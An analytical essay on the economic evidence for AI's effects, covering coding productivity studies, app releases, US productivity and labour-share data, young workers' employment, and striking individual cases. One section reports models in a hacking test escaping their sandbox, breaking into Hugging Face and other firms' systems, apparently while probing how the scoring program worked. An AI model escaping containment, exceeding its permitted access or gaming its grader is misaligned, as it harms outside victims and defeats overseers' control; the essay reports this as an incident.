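Programmers leave records at every stage of their work, so software is the best place to follow AI's effect from a single task to a finished product. That effect can shrink along the way. In *Who is using AI to code?*, Daniotti, Wachs and colleagues (2026) trained a program to recognise AI-written code in over 30 million changes on GitHub, the main site for sharing code. They estimated that AI wrote 29% of new Python functions in the United States but had raised programmers' contributions by only 3.6%.

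The company that He and colleagues studied is close to an ideal customer for AI. It sells software to other businesses, employs several hundred engineers and sets no limit on their use of AI tools. In June 2025 its chief technology officer told the engineers to double their productivity, measured by merged pull requests per engineer, within twelve months. A pull request is a proposed change to shared code, which a colleague normally reviews before it becomes part of the product.

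Active developers authored an average of 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026, 2.09 times as many. That increase includes the effects of everything else that changed at the company. To isolate AI's effect, He and colleagues compared each developer's output before and after they started using it, and subtracted the change over the same months among developers whose use had not changed. Their main estimate is that AI multiplied output by 1.46 at the level of use in April 2026. Output rose by about 12% when a developer started using AI and kept growing with use.

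The size of the effect is uncertain because developers decided for themselves when to start using AI and how much to use it. Two other statistical methods, which compare adopters only with people who had not yet adopted, give average gains of 14% and 18%, and neither is clearly different from zero. He and colleagues argue that these methods understate an effect that grows over time, because they attribute much of the rise in early 2026 to general changes over time rather than to AI. Their argument is plausible, but the range of possible effects remains wide.

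Engineers who have to meet a target can also split one change into two, but they don't seem to have done so here, since the median pull request grew from 35 lines to 61. New features and bug fixes increased faster than the total, and extra working days account for at most a fifth of the gain. The value of the additional code is hard to know, and some of the fixes may have repaired faults in AI-written code.

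Reviewers could not keep up as the number of pull requests at the company tripled, because the number of people reviewing them rose by only half. Each reviewer had twice as many to review. The share of pull requests that at least one person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, while the share that an AI reviewed rose from about 19% to 84%. The share that human reviewers commented on fell from 39% to 21%.

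Catalini and colleagues predicted this would happen when checking became the bottleneck, but the company kept it from holding back output for long by letting programs do more of the checking. The share of changes that developers later reversed stayed about the same, so there is no sign so far of a sudden drop in quality. But reversals are a crude measure, and design faults in a program can take years to become expensive.

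He and his colleagues consider their result an upper bound on what a typical company could expect. The gain was 44% in repositories (each project's store of code) created since 2022, but 12% in older ones, a gain statistically indistinguishable from zero. METR's programmers had also worked on old projects, and electric motors likewise brought the largest gains in new factories.

### From code to releases and downloads

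The company's records stop at the pull request. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) followed the work of more than 100,000 GitHub developers as far as the release, a packaged version of a program that others can install. They matched each developer who adopted a tool with a similarly active one from a year earlier, when fewer people had such tools. Their data cover autocomplete that suggests code as the developer types, agents that work alongside the developer, and agents that complete tasks alone. The table gives the change about five to seven months after adoption. A commit is a small batch of saved changes.

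| Stage | Autocomplete | Agents alongside the developer | All tools combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lines of code | +228% | +741% | about +1,630% |
| Files changed | +51% | +187% | +290% |
| Commits | +36% | +109% | +180% |
| Pull requests | +11% | +65% | +150% |
| Projects worked on | +14% | +26% | +50% |
| Releases | +10% | +20% | +30% |

A developer with every kind of AI tool produces seventeen times as many lines of code but makes only 30% more releases. This is partly because agents write more verbose code than people do, but that can't explain why releases rise less than commits. The 30% may be somewhat too low. Agents that work alone can't publish releases, so Demirer and colleagues count their effect on releases as zero, even though a person may later release code those agents wrote.

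Demirer and colleagues explain the pattern with a chain of weak links, in which each stage combines the output of the previous one with human effort. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25, so more code is a very poor replacement for someone's time. With their best-fitting values, the weak-link equation for each stage becomes

$$\frac{1}{Y^3} = \frac{0.75}{X^3} + \frac{0.25}{H^3}$$

where *X* is what arrives from the stage before, *H* is human effort at this stage, *Y* is what comes out, and all three start at 1. If autocomplete raises the lines of code to 3.28 times the starting level and human effort stays the same, the number of files changed rises by 54%. Applying the equation four more times gives 9% more releases. The observed figures were 51% and 10%.

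The equation gives nearly the same answer if code is free and unlimited. Files changed rise by 59% but releases by just under 10%, because the other stages limit the gains. Agents that work alongside developers raised releases by 20%, twice the increase the model predicts from unlimited code, so they must also be helping with later stages, such as combining changes and preparing them for review. Demirer and colleagues draw the same conclusion from the agents' effects on files, commits and pull requests, and expect the gap between code and releases to narrow as AI takes over more stages. They call the model highly stylised, and it assumes that every stage works in the same way, so its exact numbers deserve little weight.

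Developers are releasing more software. They launched between 30,000 and 50,000 new iPhone apps a month until early 2025 and about 100,000 in April 2026. New Chrome browser extensions rose from about 5,000 a month in 2023 to about 13,000. Launches on Google's app store recovered from a long decline, but they did not increase on SourceForge, an older site for desktop programs.

Although the number of new apps rose, Demirer and colleagues found no increase on any of the three stores in the total ratings or downloads that each month's new apps received in their first three months. On Apple's store, the share of new apps with fewer than ten ratings after three months rose from about 79% to 86%. They conclude that the additional apps are mostly not reaching people, either because the apps are worse or because people have limited time to find and try new ones.

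This probably goes a little too far. Even if the share of apps that find a small audience drops from 21% to 14%, the number that do so rises if launches increase by more than half, and launches on Apple's store have at least doubled. More people may therefore have found an app that suits them, although total use did not rise. An app can also be valuable because it replaces a worse one, even if total downloads don't increase.

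### Whether the bottlenecks will last

Narayanan and Kapoor (2026), in *Why AI hasn't replaced software engineers, and won't*, explain the lost gains with what they call the "decide-execute-deliver sandwich", which builds on Narayanan's point that coding is only part of an engineer's work. They argue that AI has almost eliminated the work of executing but has barely reduced the work of deciding and delivering, where delivering includes testing the code and answering for it. In studies from before coding agents, the share of developers' time spent coding ranged from 9% to 61%.

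They expect the outer layers to survive better models. Once AI can make a decision well, any competitor can have it made just as cheaply, so firms compete on harder decisions that people still make. Software also keeps getting more complicated, so there are always harder decisions to make. Delivery will still need people because somebody has to be accountable when a payment system fails, and societies can insist through law and professional norms that this be a person. The engineer of the future would resemble a crane operator, who is responsible for where the load goes but doesn't lift it himself.

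On this account AI should not replace many engineers, and Narayanan and Kapoor looked for cases where it had. The payments company Block cited AI when it cut 4,000 jobs in February 2026, but it had more than tripled its staff during the pandemic and was under financial pressure. Snap's cuts in April followed a campaign by an activist investor. The chief executive of Intuit, which makes accounting software, said that AI had nothing to do with his company's cuts in May. Narayanan and Kapoor also cite an estimate by Federal Reserve economists that employment of software engineers is still growing, but about three percentage points a year more slowly than it would without AI. That is a substantial effect for work that, on this account, AI can't take over, even if some of the engineers who are no longer employees have started their own businesses.

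The argument about deciding what to build is stronger than the one about delivering it. The records contain no evidence that AI chooses what to build better than people who know the customers. But at the company He and colleagues studied, people reviewed nearly nine in ten pull requests at first, and that share fell by a quarter in little more than a year, with no law or norm to prevent it. Narayanan and Kapoor treat poorly supervised agents as rare and irresponsible, and they say that today's AI is too unreliable for teams to ship important code without understanding it. If they are right, the delivery part of the bottleneck depends on what models can do, and reliable models would ease it.

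There is also a good case that the chain is still adjusting. Developers at the company had raised their output by about half after three months with AI and had roughly doubled it after nine. A study covering only the first three months would have missed much of the effect. It isn't clear why the gains grew. He et al. connect them with accumulated use but could not separate this from the release of better models. Demirer et al. think better models were the main reason in their data. If practice matters most, firms that start late can still catch up by using AI for a year, but if the models matter most, gains should keep rising for everyone as long as the models improve.

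Finished software takes longer still. The data on apps end in early 2026, barely a year after coding agents came into wide use, and a new app usually needs several rounds of changes before many people want it. Firms are also still retraining staff and rebuilding their review systems, as in the productivity J-curve. These delays will be a weaker explanation for poor results by 2028, when apps written with the agents of 2025 will have had three years to find users.

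App stores also leave out most of the software that engineers write. Narayanan and Kapoor note that most software engineers work in firms that sell something other than software, such as insurers or car makers. If AI lets an insurer build a program that settles claims in a day instead of a week, that program won't appear in any app store. Customers may notice the faster settlements, but economic data would reflect them only through the insurer's costs, prices and staff.

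## Jobs and productivity in national statistics

National statistics include gains like the insurer's, which don't show up in app stores. But they also reflect interest rates, immigration policy, the aftermath of the pandemic and much else, and AI's effect is hard to separate from the rest.

### American productivity since 2019

Output per hour in American businesses outside farming grew at an annualised rate (one quarter's growth scaled up to a full year) of 3.6% in the third quarter of 2026, according to preliminary figures from the Bureau of Labor Statistics reported in The Tribune (2026). Output rose by 3.7% and hours worked by 0.1%. Output per hour was 2.1% higher than a year earlier. It has grown by 2.2% a year since late 2019, compared with 1.5% in the previous business cycle, from 2007 to 2019. If that difference lasted ten years, output per hour would be about 7% higher than at the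 old rate.

The third-quarter figure may still rise, because the government has raised its estimate of GDP growth in that quarter from 3.4% to 4.3% (Dow Jones Newswires, *US-Wirtschaft überrascht*, 2026).

AI can't explain the whole improvement, since the current cycle began three years before the release of ChatGPT. Li (2026), in *Productivity-Driven Growth Confronts Elevated Inflation*, a review from the Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco, divides productivity growth into four parts:

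$$g_{Y/L} = g_{\text{capital}} + g_{\text{skills}} + g_{\text{utilisation}} + g_{\text{TFP}}$$

Labour productivity grows when workers have more equipment, when the workforce becomes more skilled or experienced, and when firms use their existing workers and machines more intensively, which is called utilisation. Total factor productivity (TFP) is the growth that these three don't explain.

| Period | Yearly growth in output per hour | Part due to TFP |
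|---|---|---|
| 1996 to 2004 | 3.3% | 2.0 points |
| 2005 to 2022 | 1.5% | 0.5 points |
| 2023 to mid-2026 | 2.5% | 0.7 points |

Productivity growth has risen by one percentage point since 2023, but total factor productivity accounts for only 0.2 points of that. Investment and utilisation together account for about 0.6 points.

Utilisation matters because a restaurant that serves more customers with the same staff produces more per hour, even if its methods haven't improved. When business slows down again, the gain disappears. Economists can't observe utilisation directly, so the San Francisco Fed estimates it and subtracts it from TFP. The August 2026 update of the San Francisco Fed's *Total Factor Productivity* (2026) shows that ordinary TFP grew by 1.1% over the four quarters to mid-2026, while the adjusted version fell by 0.42%. A single year's figure is very noisy, since the adjusted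 series swung from an annualised gain of 2.35% to a loss of 2.19% within those four quarters, so the fall doesn't mean that American technology got worse. But it also doesn't support the idea that AI has already made the economy much more efficient.

Building data centres also raises measured productivity, whether or not anyone uses them well. The asset manager GSFM's *Nonfarm Labor Productivity Growth* (2026) points out that AI investment adds to output but needs little labour. If an economy produces 100 units in 100 hours and then builds data centres worth one more unit with 0.3 more hours of labour, output per hour rises by 0.7% before the data centres start operating. The actual effect depends on how much of the equipment comes from abroad, because GDP excludes imports. Once the servers are running, they count as capital and raise output per hour again through the first term of Li's equation.

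Capital Economics, a consultancy, took a more optimistic view after productivity grew at an annualised 4.9% in the third quarter of 2025. It argued that the benefits of AI went well beyond the value of data centres, and noted that productivity was growing faster in America than in other rich countries. The weak TFP figures since then count against this view, as does Li's comparison of industries. AI adoption is highest in professional services, information, finance and education, but of these only professional services contributed more to productivity growth in 2024 and 2025 than before the pandemic.

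Slow growth in hours has other causes too. American employers added 584,000 jobs in 2025, compared with 2 million the year before, according to The Business Times' *US Q3 productivity growth unrevised* (2026). Economists cited in the article blame trade and immigration policies for reducing the demand for workers and the supply, but they also think firms are hiring less because they aren't sure how many people they will need as they invest in AI.

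Immigration can also distort measured productivity. Many firms include unauthorised immigrants in the headcount they report to the BLS, but leave them out of the unemployment insurance records that the bureau later uses to correct its figures. The Productivity Institute's *U.S. Productivity Growth Revival Appears* (2026) warns that if the corrected figures miss people who are still working, hours would look too low and productivity too high.

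None of this rules out an AI boom in its early stages. The San Francisco Fed's *Have We Entered an Era of High Productivity Growth?* (2026) uses a statistical model that assumes the economy switches between long periods of fast and slow productivity growth. With data up to the end of 2025, the model put the chance that the economy was in a fast period at 57% based on labour productivity, but only 21% based on TFP. The two measures also diverged in the mid-1990s, shortly before the computer boom became obvious. Given only data up to 1997, the model could not identify that boom with any certainty. The productivity J-curve is another reason for patience, since official figures understate the gains while firms are still reorganising.

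### Labour's share of output

Labour's share is the percentage of output that workers receive as pay and benefits. The Tribune gives it as 53.0% in the third quarter of 2026, the lowest since the series began in 1947. The share depends on pay and productivity together:

$$\text{labour share} = \frac{W H}{P Y} = \frac{W/P}{Y/H}$$

Here *W* is hourly pay, *H* is hours worked, *P* is the price of output and *Y* is the quantity. The share falls when output per hour (*Y/H*) grows faster than pay adjusted for prices (*W/P*).

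We would expect workers' share of GDP to fall if computing power were taking over work, as in Restrepo's model. But Daily Sabah's *US workers' share of GDP slides to fresh record low* (2026) notes that the share has been falling for decades, as unions weakened and manufacturers moved well-paid jobs abroad. A jump in prices can also lower it within three months. According to first estimates, the share fell from 53.7% to 52.9% in the second quarter of 2026. The Bureau of Labor Statistics (2026) reported in August that hourly pay adjusted for consumer prices fell at an annualised rate of 3.1% in the same quarter. AI would have to spread through firms remarkably fast to lower the share that quickly.

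Revisions could also undo the record. In September the bureau changed the second-quarter figure to 52.8%. Yet in November the higher figure of 53.0% was a record low, so the bureau must have revised the second quarter upwards again in between.

### How large an effect would be visible

If AI saves workers a quarter of their time on 5% of the hours they work, productivity rises by about 1.25%. Spread over two years, that adds about 0.6 percentage points a year to productivity growth. This would be valuable, since it is almost the whole difference in productivity growth between the current business cycle and the last one. But quarterly productivity growth rose from 1.2% at the end of 2025 to 3.6% in the third quarter of 2026, a change four times as large.

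Revisions to productivity figures can also be larger than AI's effect on them. In March 2026, the Bureau of Labor Statistics estimated in *Productivity and Costs* (2026) that productivity grew 2.8% in the last quarter of 2025, but it later cut the figure to 1.2%.

A rough calculation gives the time it would take to detect such an effect. If *s* is the typical size of random swings in quarterly growth and *d* is AI's contribution, the average over *n* quarters stands out from the noise once

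$$n \approx \left(\frac{2s}{d}\right)^2$$

The San Francisco Fed's figures for the four quarters to mid-2026 give an *s* of about 1.9 points. With a *d* of 0.6, *n* is 40 quarters, or ten years, by which time many other things would have changed. With a *d* of 2 points, *n* is less than a year. These are only orders of magnitude, because four quarters are too few to estimate *s* well and the formula treats each quarter's swing as independent and the earlier growth rate as known. The official figures are still good evidence that AI is not already adding several points a year to growth, but they are nearly useless for deciding whether it adds half a point, which is roughly what workers' own estimates of their time savings would imply.

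### Young workers in exposed occupations

Employment data are more informative because economists can compare groups of workers who face the same economy but differ in how much of their work AI can do. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026), an update of a paper first published in August 2025, is the best-known example. It uses monthly records from ADP, the largest American payroll company, for between 3.5 and 5 million employees at firms that stayed in the data from January 2021 to June 2026. It ranks occupations by how much of the work a language model could help with or take over, and divides them into five groups.

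Among workers aged 22 to 25, employment in the two most exposed groups fell by about 11% between November 2022, when ChatGPT came out, and June 2026. In the other three groups it rose by about 10%. The headline figure is the shortfall from what exposed jobs would have had if they had kept pace:

$$1 - \frac{1 - 0.11}{1 + 0.10} \approx 0.19$$

The gap was 15% in July 2025, so it is still widening. It comes from reduced hiring rather than layoffs, and base pay has hardly changed.

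Brynjolfsson and colleagues found no comparable gap among experienced workers, although a collapse in demand for software should have hurt programmers in their forties too. Using Anthropic's records of conversations with Claude, they also found that young workers lost ground in occupations where people mostly hand whole tasks over to AI, but not in those where people mostly use it to help with their own work. Beginners may be more vulnerable because they rely on textbook knowledge, which models have plenty of, while experienced workers also know things that nobody has written down.

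The overall effect on employment is small. Workers aged 22 to 25 make up less than a tenth of the sample, so even if AI caused the entire gap, the missing jobs would be little more than 1% of the total. Employment grew by 6% across the whole sample and by 4% in the most exposed fifth of occupations.

The age comparison has a weakness, though. Employers have been hiring and firing little, which hurts people looking for a first job far more than people who already have one. Exposed occupations also tend to require a degree, so their workers often enter the labour market in this age range. Brynjolfsson and colleagues reply that they find a similar gap in jobs that don't need a degree.

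Education is the most serious problem for the result. In the sample of firms observed since 2018, employment of young workers fell by 18 percentage points in the most exposed fifth of occupations relative to the least exposed. When Brynjolfsson and colleagues compare occupations with similar shares of graduates, the relative fall is 9 points. In the sample that starts in 2021, the same adjustment reduces it from 19 points to 6, which is not statistically distinguishable from zero. If something else has been hurting graduates, such as lost schooling in the pandemic, the smaller figures are better estimates. But if AI mainly replaces what people learn at college, adjusting for education removes part of AI's effect.

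Exposed occupations had also boomed during the pandemic, so some decline was likely. They have lost roughly 30 points relative to the least exposed occupations since their peak in mid-2020, and about 13 of those points only reversed the boom. But they were back at their old level by late 2022 and then kept falling for more than three years. Rising interest rates don't seem to explain this, since adjusting for each occupation's sensitivity to them barely changes the result.

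Between 2022 and 2024, the most exposed young workers fell behind the least exposed by 13 points at ADP's clients but by only 2 points in the Census Bureau's national survey, a gap small enough to be due to chance. The two sources agree closely for professional, information and financial services, where both show a gap of more than 20 points, but they disagree about education, health and public administration. Changes in how the bureau weights the survey may explain part of the disagreement, but some young people may also have found exposed jobs at employers outside the ADP sample. The 19% is therefore a poor estimate for the country as a whole. Brynjolfsson and colleagues call their results descriptive rather than causal.

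### Remote work as a rival explanation

*The Broken Ladder* (Lambert and Schindler, 2026) argues that much of the apparent effect of AI is really an effect of working from home. Beginners are harder to supervise remotely and learn less, so firms have more reason to hire experienced workers. The occupations that can be done from home are largely the ones that AI can help with. The two kinds of exposure have a rank correlation of 0.77, where 1 would mean that they rank occupations identically.

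A correlation this strong can make an innocent cause look guilty. If *b* is the effect that a study of AI exposure alone would find, then, with both exposures measured on the same scale,

$$b = \beta_{\text{AI}} + 0.77\,\beta_{\text{remote}}$$

where each *β* is a true effect. Suppose AI has no effect at all and remote work reduces the share of new hires who are juniors by 5 percentage points. A study that ignores remote work would still find an AI effect of 3.9 points. The reverse is equally true, so one has to estimate both effects together.

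Lambert and Schindler compared the effects of AI and remote work using 243 million new hires and 407 million job advertisements in the United States, Britain, Canada and Australia between 2017 and 2025. When they tested each factor separately, high exposure to either one predicted a fall of around 5 percentage points in the junior share. When they included both, the effect of remote work remained, but the effect of AI shrank sharply and was often indistinguishable from zero. They got similar results when they measured remote work by the remote jobs firms had actually advertised, rather than by a rating of which jobs could be remote.

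The timing also favours them in one respect. Forked Lightning's *Remote work containerized the office, paving the way for AI* emphasises that junior hiring began its relative decline in early 2022, months before ChatGPT's release. Frank, Sabet and colleagues (2026), in *AI-exposed jobs deteriorated before ChatGPT*, found a similar pattern in more than 10 million LinkedIn profiles. Graduates from 2022 onwards took longer to find jobs with high exposure to language models, but the deterioration began before ChatGPT was released.

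Other studies also link remote work to worse outcomes for young and new workers. New York Fed researchers connect remote-eligible jobs with as much as 64% of the rise in youth unemployment since the pandemic, according to Allwork.Space's *Remote Work May Be To Blame For Gen Z’s Entry-Level Hiring Crisis* (2026). Temple University (2026) reports that the economist Joshua Mask found lower earnings among new workers in occupations exposed to remote work, but no consistent harm to new workers in occupations exposed to AI. Nick Bloom, who studies remote work at Stanford, warned against confusing the damage from lockdowns with the lasting effects of working from home, quoted in Built In's *Remote Work May Be a Bigger Threat to New Grads Than AI*.

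When a study estimates two closely related effects together, it tends to credit the cause it measures better. Ratings of what GPT-4 could do in 2023 are a crude guide to where firms use AI in 2025. Lambert and Schindler simulated this problem and concluded that the AI ratings would have to be implausibly bad to reverse their finding. But when Brynjolfsson and colleagues followed the same method as closely as they could with the payroll data, AI exposure still predicted a fall in junior hiring. In their main analysis, adjusting for remote work reduced the relative decline only from 18 points to 15. They also found the gap in jobs that people can't do from home, such as bank teller and receptionist.

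The disagreement probably comes from the data, since Lambert and Schindler relied on online profiles and advertisements, and defined juniors partly by job title instead of age. Their data also end in 2025, while the ADP gap kept widening into 2026. A cause that is still growing explains this widening more easily than a change in working habits that mostly happened in 2020 and 2021, though firms may take years to adapt their hiring. The two causes may also work together. Forked Lightning argues that remote work split office jobs into separate digital tasks, which made the routine ones easier to automate.

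### Total employment and the Danish records

Torsten Slok, chief economist of the investment firm Apollo, wrote in a post quoted by Fortune (2026) that "there is zero evidence of job losses because of AI". This is defensible for the workforce as a whole, because American unemployment has stayed close to 4% since late 2024. It is too strong for young workers, whose job losses are certainly evidence, though they may have several causes. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) also cites a study of one online freelancing platform, where writing jobs fell by 2% and writers' monthly earnings by 5.2% within four months of ChatGPT's release. Clients can drop a freelancer immediately, whereas a firm that needs fewer employees may not replace those who leave.

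Wu (September 2026) found no spike in unemployment among recent graduates. But the unemployment rate can miss weak hiring in this group. A graduate who waits tables because no law firm is hiring counts as employed, and one who stays at university for another degree usually doesn't count as looking for work. Frank and colleagues had a similar difficulty with unemployment insurance claims, which many new graduates can't make because they have not yet had a job.

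According to Lambert and Schindler, Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard linked representative surveys of AI adoption in Denmark to official employment records and found little effect on earnings or hours two years after ChatGPT's release. The surveys measure AI use directly, which avoids the guesswork of rating occupations, and the records avoid relying on workers' memory of their pay. But people choose whether to use AI, and if the more capable or ambitious workers adopt it first, their success can hide harm that AI does to others. Comparing users with non-users also misses any effect shared by both groups, and the records don't show jobs that employers decided not to create. The results cover only the period up to late 2024, before coding agents became common.

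### More capable systems

The payroll data end in June 2026, before GPT-6 Astra existed, and mostly reflect hiring decisions that firms made with earlier models in mind. They count against forecasts that chatbots would quickly eliminate white-collar work, including the one that Altman has since withdrawn. They can't show what effect a system able to do whole jobs would have, because no employer has yet had the chance to use one. In the earlier weak-link example, growth looked ordinary for 25 years before it accelerated, so stable data so far offer little reassurance about later effects.

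If AI caused even half of the gap among young workers, it began to change whom firms hire within about three years of the technology's release. That is far quicker than the decades Narayanan and Kapoor expect reorganisation to take, although hiring fewer beginners is a much easier change than redesigning a firm. If remote work and education explain nearly all of the gap, there is little sign in the data that firms have responded to AI at all.

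Judgement and unwritten knowledge appear to protect experienced workers now, so a more capable AI that acquired them would extend the gap to older age groups. Among workers aged 26 to 30, the most exposed occupations have already fallen 7 points behind the least exposed in the sample that begins in 2021. The difference is 5 points in the longer-running sample, which chance could explain, and no similar gap appears among people in their forties. Layoffs in exposed jobs would also rise if firms began to replace staff rather than hire fewer beginners. Either change could show up in monthly payroll records within a few months, long before anyone could find it in the productivity figures.

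## Individual cases of large effects without wide adoption

The argument for slow diffusion applies best to effects that grow with the number of users. If AI saves an accountant two hours a week, the total saving depends on how many accountants use it. But once one person uses AI to prove a theorem, every mathematician can build on the result. One engineer can use AI to rewrite a program that thousands of companies run, and they will receive the new version as an ordinary update. An AI-assisted break-in at a shared service can affect everyone who relies on it, including people who have never used AI.

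Security is the clearest example, because an attacker who tries many targets has to succeed only once. If each of *n* organisations has an independent chance *q* of a break-in, the chance of at least one is

$$P = 1-(1-q)^n$$

If each of 200 organisations has an independent 1% chance of being broken into, the chance of at least one break-in is 87%. Low AI adoption among the 200 doesn't protect them, since only the attacker needs AI. Most such break-ins would do little damage, so this calculation gives no reason to expect a catastrophe.

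### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing the hacking abilities of several models in an environment that should have cut them off from the internet. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that the models got out and compromised parts of the company's own research infrastructure and Hugging Face's systems. The models also entered other companies' environments, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). METR found that about 700 of the roughly 1,200 agents in the test took part in the attack, and concluded that they were mainly trying to learn how the scoring program worked.

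The model mainly responsible was for internal research only, so it had no customers. OpenAI had also reduced the model's safeguards for the test, so a released product might not have behaved the same way. But the victims were outside the company and had not chosen to use the model.

OpenAI and Hugging Face both acknowledge that OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, so there is little doubt that it happened, but the full extent of the break-in is harder to establish. OpenAI brought in the security firm CrowdStrike to check its understanding of what the models had done, and asked the non-profits METR and Redwood Research for an assessment. Their 91-page analysis covers only 7 to 13 July, at OpenAI's request, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). OpenAI says it had missed several warning signs in the weeks before.

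At the end of July, Anthropic disclosed that its models had similarly escaped test environments and entered other organisations' systems on three occasions, according to FedScoop's *Public interest coalition urges Congress to investigate OpenAI, Hugging Face hack*.

### OpenAI's mathematics release

OpenAI's mathematical results also came from a model that nobody outside the company could use. The company published 722 manuscripts on 6 October, grouped into 372 families of related results. International Business Times Australia's *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs* lists some of the claims, including proofs of the Unique Games Conjecture, a central open question about which problems computers can solve even approximately, and of a weaker version of the Riemann hypothesis about prime numbers. OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* reports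 that an average result used about as much computing power as three hours of ChatGPT Pro.

The next day OpenAI withdrew three of the manuscripts. A sign error had invalidated an argument in one, and the other two depended on it. The company revised 14 more, as Retraction Watch reported in *‘Give this paper a good review’*.

About 42% of the main results come with a proof in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step of an argument. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, worries mainly about the rest. He expects most of the results to be correct or fixable, but thinks some proofs will contain errors, possibly serious ones (Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026)). The group of mathematicians that advised OpenAI has said that its involvement does not validate the results.

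A successful Lean check doesn't establish whether a result is new or important, according to Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs*. It also doesn't guarantee that the code proves what the accompanying paper describes. On 8 September, OpenAI announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. Its agents took about 88 hours to find the proof and another 17 to formalise and check it, according to Mediafax's *OpenAI publică sute de rezultate matematice generate de un model AI*.

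A team led by Anders Hansen of the University of Cambridge then found that the Lean code and the paper don't match. Hansen thinks the code contains a different solution from the one in the paper, and OpenAI says its models may have found two different proofs (Hindustan Times' *OpenAI's approach to mathematics does not add up*). Two months after the announcement, mathematicians were still trying to follow the argument.

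Human attention is the bottleneck in checking these results. If one specialist needed two weeks for each family of results, checking the whole October release would take about 14 years of work. Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London looked at 30 manuscripts in number theory. Seven seemed relevant to him, and only one of them had a formal check, according to Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026). Another mathematician told a colleague that, as a journal editor, he would have put a paper on one of his favourite problems "straight into the bin" because he couldn't understand it.

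Others are far more enthusiastic. Michael Douglas, a mathematician at Harvard, said the release began "a new era" for mathematics and mathematical physics. If even just the formally checked results prove new and important, a single laboratory will have contributed more to some fields in a few weeks than their specialists normally do in years. This could change what mathematicians work on even if they don't adopt AI themselves. But practical benefits would still have to go through the usual stages. For example, OpenAI later claimed to have disproved the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which says that certain problems can't have fast algorithms. That claim reopens the question of how fast such algorithms could be, but somebody would still have to find one fast enough to be useful.

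### Bun and the enzyme dispute

Software can reach its users much faster than a theorem can. Bun is a program that runs code written in JavaScript, one of the main languages of the web. In 2026, AI agents rewrote its 535,496 lines of code in another programming language in 11 days, or about 48,700 lines a day, under one supervising engineer. To read them all, the engineer would have had to read 81 lines a minute for ten hours a day, so confidence in the new version has to come mostly from automatic tests.

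A port is unusually easy to check this way, because engineers can run the old and new versions on the same inputs and compare the results without having to decide what the program should do. This helps explain why the agents could do so much on an established project, although a study by He and colleagues found no clear gain from AI in older code at the company they studied. It also limits how far the case generalises, because most software work doesn't begin with a finished program that already gives the right answers. Users hardly notice a successful port, at least at first, and the benefits come later if the new code is easier to maintain or fails less often.

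Anthropic sells coding agents and has owned Bun since December 2025, so it has an interest in how people judge the port. In a May 2026 essay, *Did Google's AI agents really build an operating system for $916?*, Narayanan, Kapoor and several colleagues used a similar claim to argue for independent evaluation.

The same caution applies to Anthropic's announcement on 23 September that Claude had helped discover a new enzyme system. Reuters reported the announcement, but The New York Times then reported that a research group in Copenhagen objected. The group said it had studied the system for four years and had shared its findings with Claude.

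The dispute is about what Claude contributed, and the enzyme system could be real and useful whoever is right. If Claude worked out the essential idea from public data, the case is evidence that AI can make discoveries in biology. If the idea was already in the material the group had shared, the case is evidence only that AI can help scientists organise their results. A fair test would give the model only the information available before the group began, but that is hard to arrange afterwards.

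OpenAI faces a similar complaint about Navier–Stokes. The mathematicians Tristan Buckmaster and Levent Alpöge, who had been working on the problem, allege that the company accessed their data and used their ideas. OpenAI denies this, according to Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026).

### Persuasion through existing networks

An experiment can separate the AI's contribution from people's more cleanly than a dispute over credit can. In *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (2026), a preprint from the UK AI Security Institute and the University of Oxford, Hackenburg and colleagues found that AI systems out-persuaded debate champions and were nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at getting people to donate real money.

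A campaign could use this ability without any change in how voters or donors live, because strangers can already reach them by phone and message. A single organisation could hold thousands of conversations at once. But people in an experiment have agreed to take part, whereas most people ignore unexpected messages. If only a tenth as many people would talk to an AI as to a canvasser at the door, an AI that was three times as effective in each conversation would be about 70% less effective per person approached. The AI could still raise more in total, because approaching another person costs almost nothing. People might also lose patience with it, and we can't know from a preprint published in June how they will react after a year of such messages.

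In an earlier essay, Narayanan and Kapoor examined 78 election deepfakes and concluded that political misinformation is not an AI problem. The experiment doesn't refute that conclusion, which concerns false images and recordings more than conversation, but it does show that AI can have an advantage over experts at influencing people one at a time.

### How the cases came to light

People hear about these cases because they are striking, and in most of them a developer announced its own success. OpenAI gave its model roughly 4,000 problems and published the results it judged significant, about one family of results for every 11 problems. This ratio isn't a success rate, because the model may also have solved problems that OpenAI considered too minor to publish. Sutherland wants the company to release the unsolved problems too, because without them nobody outside OpenAI can tell which kinds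 of mathematics the model is bad at.

OpenAI also has a commercial reason to publicise such results. Information Age suggests that results in research-level mathematics may persuade people that AGI is close, which would help the company before its planned stock market launch.

These cases are good evidence that large effects are possible without wide adoption, but poor evidence of how common they will be, because successes are more likely to be reported than failures. Suppose a system solves a hard problem once in a thousand attempts. After 100,000 attempts, there would be about 100 successes to announce, and readers could learn almost nothing from them about how the system would do on the next problem. But the 100 problems would still be solved, provided somebody could tell the successes from the failures. The same is true of attacks, where one success can do harm and the failures have little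 consequence.

Bad events can also go unreported, because a company may not notice a break-in or may have reasons to keep quiet about it. OpenAI missed warning signs, so the public record of such incidents is probably incomplete.

### Whether institutions adapt

Narayanan and Kapoor reply to such arguments that capability is not power, and that people strengthen their defences and institutions as new threats appear. The mathematics release supports them fairly well. Mathematicians set up an independent advisory group in September, and it published recommendations for AI companies within weeks. OpenAI followed some of them in October, when it released Lean proofs, summaries of the model's reasoning and estimates of the computing power used, but it did not publish the prompts. A proof also has little influence on mathematics if nobody can read or trust it, however capable the model that wrote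 it. Later in October, OpenAI announced a result on Yang–Mills theory, which underlies much of particle physics, but it has kept the 1,147-page proof private while five physicists decide what to do with it.

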